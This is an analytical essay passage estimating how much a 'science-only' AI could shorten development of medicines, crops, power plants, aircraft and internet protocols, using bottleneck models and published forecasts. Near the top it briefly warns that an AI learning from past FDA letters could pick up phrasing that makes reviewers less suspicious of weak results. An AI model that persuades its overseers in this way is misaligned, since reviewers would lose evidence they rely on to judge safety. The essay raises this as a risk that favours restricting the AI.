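A safety dossier consists largely of data and calculations, but it also has to answer a reviewer's questions. Guidelines already list much of what the reviewer will ask, so an AI can check a dossier against them without having to predict how the reviewer thinks. An AI could also learn from past decisions. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters declining to approve applications in their current form. From these an AI could learn, for example, that a missing stability test often delays approval.

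The AI could also learn which phrases make reviewers less suspicious of a weak result. Their approval would then be weaker evidence that the product is safe, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example. Leaving this knowledge out may cause some delay. In the United States, a major amendment during a drug review can add three months, and an experienced regulatory writer might have foreseen the question that led to it. But if the AI can find the gap by examining the evidence, it doesn't need to know who will ask about it.

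Trial design needs facts about behaviour. Suppose a fraction w of the patients given a drug stop taking it almost immediately and get no benefit. The average effect shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size, so the number of patients needed grows by a factor of

1/(1 − w)²

If 20% of patients stop treatment, the trial needs 56% more patients, so a trial that needed 64 per arm would need 100. This is an ordinary statistical calculation, with w, the share of patients who stop, as an input.

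The hard part is estimating w. A statistician can get it from old trials of similar drugs without knowing why those patients stopped. But a designer may want to replace monthly clinic visits with weekly ones, which would give better data and be more of a burden on patients. If nobody has tried that schedule, predicting how many patients will leave requires some idea of what it would be like for them. The company could instead ask patients or run a small pilot, then give the AI the result.

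### Narrow and generous readings

How much of this work a science-only AI could do depends on how strictly we read "science-only". On a *narrow* reading, its data about people covers only their bodies, such as the load on a child's neck or how fast a liver breaks down a drug. A human has to supply any fact about people's choices as a fixed number. On a *generous* reading, the AI may also use published rules and statistics about how groups behave, but it still doesn't model individuals or try to influence anyone.

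| Task | Narrow reading | Generous reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | Calculates the trial's size from a dropout rate someone supplies | Estimates dropout from old trials and compares visit schedules |
| Patient recruitment | Specifies which patients are medically suitable | Searches records and predicts which hospitals will recruit fastest |
| Safety dossier | Analyses the evidence and prepares tables | Drafts the whole text from guidelines and past decisions |
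| Grid study | Calculates power flows for a given list of plants | Estimates which plants will probably withdraw |
| Code migration | Changes code and runs tests | Uses records of how people use the program to decide what to move first |
| Land negotiation | Maps possible routes | Estimates typical rents, but can't bargain |
| Retraining of users | Simplifies the mechanism | Uses error statistics to find confusing steps, but can't teach |

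In grid studies the difference could amount to months, because late withdrawals cause many of the restudies. The version of SUGAR that MISO uses takes the list of plants as given, although Pearl Street offers other software to handle the uncertainty that withdrawals create, according to ESIG. Past records are enough to predict that about a third of developers will leave, but predicting whether a particular developer will leave if its share of the bill rises by $7 million is closer to modelling how people think, even if the program uses only financial data.

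The generous reading therefore reduces the safety that the restriction was meant to provide. People could limit this loss by giving the AI a table of dropout rates but not the patients' diaries, and by choosing which behavioural statistics it receives. That would slow the work a little and require someone to check what the data reveal.

Of the measured cases, SUGAR is closest to the narrow reading, because it solves equations about power flows and follows written rules. The Google and Amazon migrations used language models trained on human writing, so they don't show that an AI ignorant of people could do the same work. Even a narrow system would learn something about people from ordinary code, which contains comments such as "customers hate this message" and variables for a person's age or income.

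## Estimates of how much time could be saved

An AI that did only the scientific work, and did it very well, could save roughly a tenth to a half of the time most of these technologies take to reach their first users. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how much of the testing and approval time is technical work and how much is waiting.

### Three calculations

The first calculation removes the design time that thinking alone could save. The second also divides by ten the time spent on technical work in later stages, such as analysing trial data or checking whether a new plant would overload the grid. The third also includes the time saved if people change the rules or the way they organise the work. An AI could suggest such changes, but people would have to agree to them, and they could make many of them without AI.

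Making design instant would save less time than the whole design stage takes, because that stage also includes testing on animals, growing plants and building the first aircraft. The table shows what each calculation assumes.

| Case | Years now | Design time saved, years | Years after design | Technical share of those years | Saved by new rules or organisation, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine, to approval | 9.8 | 1.3–2.6 | 7.2 | 10–25% | 1–2.5 |
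| GM crop trait, to launch | 16.5 | 2.3–4.5 | 9.7 | 10–20% | 2.5–5 |
| Solar farm, to operation | 6.5 | 0.2–0.5 | 5.5 | 10–35% | 0.9–2 |
| First-of-a-kind plant, to the end of start-up | 9.9 | 0.7–1.4 | 7.8 | 20–45% | 0.5–1 |
| Boeing 777-9, to first delivery | 14.1 | 1.5–3 | 7.9 | 25–60% | 0.5–2 |
| Starship, to orbit | 10 | 0.7–1.4 | 7.2 | 10–30% | 0.4–1 |
| EUV lithography, to volume production | 33 | 2–6 | 13 | 10–30% | 3–7 |
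| Arizona chip factory, to volume production | 4.5 | 0–0.3 | 3.6 | 10–25% | 0.5–1.3 |
| Post-quantum web encryption, to half of traffic | 9 | 0.4–0.9 | 8.1 | 20–50% | 0.5–1.5 |
| IPv6, to half of Google's users | 32.3 | 2–5 | 27.3 | 5–15% | 5–15 |

The technical shares are judgements, and readers who disagree can use their own. The 777-9 has the highest share because analysis and documents took up so much of its delay. The upper figure for the solar farm is about what the Midwestern grid operator saved by automating the first phase of its studies.

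Most of the figures in the last column come from things people have already done. A two-month FDA review would save about a year on a medicine, and Eli Lilly saved up to two and a half years by reorganising its drug development. The upper figure for the chip factory is the difference between TSMC's factories in Arizona and Taiwan. The seven years for EUV are the years in the 1990s when the main obstacle was finding money and backers. The 15 years for IPv6 are more speculative, because they assume that a few large companies could have got it adopted as they later did with TLS 1.3.

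On the optimistic figures for a medicine, instant design cuts the total time from 9.8 years to 7.2. A quarter of the remaining time, 1.8 years, is technical work, and cutting that to 0.18 years reduces the total to 5.6. New rules and organisation save another 2.5 years, leaving 3.1.

| Case | Years now | Instant design | Faster technical work too | Time saved so far | New rules or organisation too |
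|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | 9.8 | 7.2–8.5 | 5.6–7.9 | 20–43% | 3.1–6.9 |
| GM crop trait | 16.5 | 12.0–14.2 | 10.3–13.3 | 19–38% | 5.3–10.8 |
| Solar farm | 6.5 | 6.0–6.3 | 4.3–5.8 | 11–34% | 2.3–4.9 |
| First-of-a-kind plant | 9.9 | 8.5–9.2 | 5.3–7.8 | 21–46% | 4.3–7.3 |
| Boeing 777-9 | 14.1 | 11.1–12.6 | 6.8–10.8 | 23–52% | 4.8–10.3 |
| Starship | 10 | 8.6–9.3 | 6.7–8.7 | 13–33% | 5.7–8.3 |
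| EUV lithography | 33 | 27–31 | 23–30 | 10–29% | 16–27 |
| Arizona chip factory | 4.5 | 4.2–4.5 | 3.4–4.2 | 7–25% | 2.1–3.7 |
| Post-quantum web encryption | 9 | 8.1–8.6 | 4.5–7.1 | 21–51% | 3.0–6.6 |
| IPv6 | 32.3 | 27–30 | 24–29 | 10–27% | 9–24 |

Even on the optimistic figures, technical AI would at most roughly double the speed of any of these projects. A more powerful AI would save little extra time. For example, doing the technical work on the medicine instantly instead of ten times faster would save only another two months. For the solar farm, the chip factory and IPv6, changes to rules or organisation would save about as much time as the AI, or more.

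Only the two internet rows include uptake. If a medicine takes another five years to spread, the AI saves 13 to 29% of the total time instead of 20 to 43%. If it spreads as slowly as beta-blockers did, the saving falls to between 6 and 12%.

The calculation also assumes that the AI produces the same products sooner, but it might produce better ones. A drug with twice the effect needs much smaller trials, which could save roughly another two years. Better designs could also mean fewer lost rockets and fewer faults for an airliner's test pilots to find. These savings are hard to quantify because they depend on how good the designs turn out to be.

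### Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, the economist whose model includes the strength of bottlenecks, asks how much more progress a research dollar would buy if AI improved. In the model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a number called θ (theta), which measures how badly a slow task holds back the rest. If r is the output of each task, progress is proportional to

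(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine makes one of them infinitely productive. If θ is 1, this formula gives an ordinary average, so progress has no limit. If θ is −1, it gives a harmonic mean, and progress can at most double, because the other task is as slow as before. More negative values of θ mean tighter bottlenecks.

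Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour costs, roughly in line with American and OECD statistics. With θ at −1, infinitely capable machines would raise progress 2.25-fold, the product of two equal effects. The project becomes 1.5 times as productive because the machine tasks no longer hold it up, and the human tasks get 1.5 times the budget because the money once spent on machine tasks can go to them.

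More generally, if h is the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI has not made limitless, the ceiling on progress when θ is −1 is

1/h²

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | h | Most that progress can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44-fold |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25-fold |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4-fold |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225-fold |
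| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18-fold |

The last row applies the formula to a combination that Jones doesn't calculate, in which AI takes over nearly all the human work but half of the machine tasks stay as they are. The ceiling then drops from 225-fold to about 18-fold. This case matters because "machines" here include microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings, and better software doesn't provide an unlimited supply of those.

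Having AI take over more tasks therefore increases progress more than making it better at a few. Jones calculates that a tenfold rise in progress is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to achieve that rise, compared with ten times if it takes over 80%.

The value of θ is uncertain. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1, but the study compared teams of people, not people and machines. Jones also argues more simply that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. The 2.25-fold ceiling would rise to 3.4-fold if θ were −0.5 and fall to 1.8-fold if θ were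 −2.

These figures measure progress per dollar, so they can't be converted directly into calendar time. If the tasks that take up a third of a project's time become instant, the project finishes 1.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The other factor of 1.5 in Jones's result comes from moving money to the slow tasks, which helps only where extra spending makes those tasks faster. A drug company can recruit patients faster by paying for more hospitals, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up to three years that way. It could spend the money on a trial of another drug at the same time, which would count as more progress per dollar even though neither trial ended any sooner.

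The model also describes only the initial gain. That gain shrinks over time if the remaining problems in a field get harder as researchers solve the easy ones.

### Published forecasts for medicines

Forecasts of how much time AI could save in drug development differ by a factor of more than ten. The smallest is the Tufts estimate for a single AI agent that monitors cancer trials. Axios reported a saving of about 10 weeks, but Medable (2026), the company that sells the agent, gives about 18. The higher figure is probably right, because the savings it includes add up to about that much, with 109 to 119 days from faster enrolment and about two weeks from closing the trial's database sooner. Even 18 weeks is only 3 or 4% of a ten-year development.

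Medable supplied the data on time savings, so the estimate isn't fully independent. Medable's chief medical officer told PharmaVoice that the estimate accounts for people checking the agent's work. The officer expected similar results outside cancer but said nobody had modelled them yet.

A larger, widely repeated estimate is a saving of three years, or 20 to 25%. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, takes it from a Goldman Sachs report called "Byte-ology". About a year and a half of the saving would come from faster discovery, and the rest from faster recruitment and data analysis in trials.

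The highest forecast comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In its 2024 announcement, ITIF said that AI may cut drug development times "by roughly half", from a starting point of 15 to 16 years. But one of the main projections in its report, *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), is a cut of 25 to 50% in discovery and preclinical work alone. Those stages take five to six years, so the saving would be 1.3 to 3 years, or 8 to 20% of the total. Even if discovery and preclinical work took no time, companies would still have to cut two years or more from trials and review to halve the total.

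| Forecast | What AI speeds up | Starting point | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts | Monitoring of cancer trials | About 10 years | 18 weeks, or 3–4% |
| Goldman Sachs | Discovery, recruitment and data analysis | 12–15 years, implied by its percentages | 3 years, or 20–25% |
| ITIF, projection for early stages | Discovery and preclinical work | 15–16 years | 1.3–3 years, or 8–20% |
| ITIF, announcement | Every stage | 15–16 years | About half |

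The first three forecasts are compatible, since Tufts looked at one tool and Goldman Sachs added up many. Goldman's 20 to 25% is near the bottom of the 20 to 43% in the calculation for medicines above, which is reasonable for a forecast about AI tools that companies might soon use. ITIF's "half" is above the top of that range. Companies might still save that much time with much more effective drugs or new rules, but the early evidence in ITIF's report doesn't show a saving that large. The report cites drug candidates that reached human trials in as little as 12 months, and one respiratory programme in which the start-up QuantHealth says its software shortened trials by 11 months on average.

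So far, drug development as a whole hasn't become faster. IQVIA (2026) found that development times were as long as at any point in the past decade. *How AI is supercharging drug development* (Axios, 2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by July 2026. This is weak evidence against the forecasts because, according to ITIF, the first AI-designed compound entered human trials in about January 2020. At the average pace of seven years from first trial to approval, even a successful drug that started then wouldn't be approved until 2027.

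### More successes without faster drugs

AI could greatly shorten the wait for new treatments by raising the share of drugs that win approval, even if each drug takes as long to develop as before. Suppose one drug for an untreated disease enters human trials each year, and 10% of these drugs eventually win approval. A new treatment then arrives every ten years on average. If AI raises the success rate to 30%, one arrives every 3.3 years.

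The wait for the first treatment also gets shorter. If the first drug enters trials today and each drug takes 7.2 years, patients wait an average of 16.2 years for a success at the lower rate (nine years until the successful drug enters trials, then 7.2 more). At the higher rate they wait 9.5 years. That saves 6.7 years, compared with at most 2.6 years from instant design.

Higher success rates in drug trials save less time when many companies are working on the same disease. If ten drugs for a disease entered trials each year, tripling the success rate would bring the first treatment only about six months sooner. Higher success rates therefore save the most time for neglected diseases, where years can pass after a failure before anyone tries again.

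A 30% success rate would be a large improvement on the US health department's data, in which about 12.5% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach approval. If the other steps stayed the same, Phase 2 success would have to rise from 36% to about 86% to bring the total to 30%. Goldman Sachs estimated an overall success rate of about 10% for roughly 100 AI-developed candidates, compared with 6% historically, with gains in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. But IQVIA's comparison of small companies found an advantage only in Phase 1. Axios reports that some investors worry that AI models take too little account of how differently people respond to a drug.

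Companies' own claims can also make success seem closer than it is. ITIF reports that QuantHealth's software predicted Phase 2 results with 88% accuracy and compares this with the 28.9% of Phase 2 trials that succeed. The success rate is the wrong baseline for accuracy, because someone who predicted that every trial would fail would be right about 71% of the time. The software's 88% is still better, and a company that could trust such predictions would drop many weak drugs before testing them.

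### Could a century of progress fit into ten years?

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. They include gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a shortage of talent seems to limit them. The same few researchers often make several, and some discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists learned of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

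Amodei then allows about one year for each drug, with many drugs in development at once and a few rounds of trial and error. Even he thinks 100 years of progress in one year is very unlikely.

A tenfold rise in discoveries is compatible with the much smaller time savings calculated above, because discoveries can come more often without each one reaching patients much sooner. Suppose discoveries start coming ten times as fast today, and trials and factories expand to keep up. If each discovery takes a year to become an approved treatment, patients will have 90 years' worth of treatments after ten years. At 5.6 years each, the optimistic figure for technical AI, they will have 44 years' worth, and at 7.9 years each, 21. Even 21 would be extraordinary for one decade. But the difference between 21 and 90 comes entirely from the time after the discovery, and some of Amodei's ways to shorten that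 time are political changes that a science-only AI couldn't make, such as improving the clinical trial system or creating new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on these later steps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long causal chain separates a more capable AI from any effect on society, and that many of the limits lie outside the AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan identifies speed limits on invention, on turning inventions into products and on their spread. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a piece with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes how such a limit would work for a product like a self-driving car. Its makers have to wait for it to fail in the real world to learn from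 its failures, and people may not want it tested on them.

IPv6, beta-blockers and the 777-9 all support this view. TLS 1.3, which spread across most of the web within years, is a good counterexample. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. The disagreement is mostly about AI itself, which spreads as software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for physical technologies developed with AI's help, because a new reactor still has to be built and a new crop still has to go through growing seasons.

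Economists have tried to work out what such limits mean for the whole economy. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Similarly, in medicine, genome sequencing has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to OpenAI.

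Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model economic growth by treating every task as a *weak link*. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, the remaining task would still limit what the economy could produce. They estimate that productivity in American business would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Better machines on the same tasks would have contributed little by themselves.

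In Jones and Tonetti's model, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". They warn that the draft's numbers may change.

Critics object that such models work from a fixed list of tasks, while a capable AI would look for ways to avoid the slow ones. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by letting people invent new procedures for the same task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to an ox and plough and then to a tractor guided by satellite. If a new procedure is good enough, the task stops causing delays, which has much the same effect as removing it from the list. The more important disagreement is about how soon the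 last slow tasks will stop causing delays. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades in which each new machine did one kind of job, and those decades are a poor guide if AI can learn almost any job and robots follow soon after.

Medicine already has examples of such detours, including the diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials. ITIF describes another, Trial Pathfinder, a Stanford system that analysed completed lung cancer trials and found that looser entry criteria could double the number of eligible patients without more serious side effects. If recruitment speeds up in proportion, a 16-month recruitment would take eight months without anyone having to persuade patients faster.

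Faster routes around slow steps take time to establish. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint, for example, took 12 years. A science-only AI could find many more such routes than people have, but in the first few years most products would probably still take the old route while regulators and companies decided whether to trust the new one.
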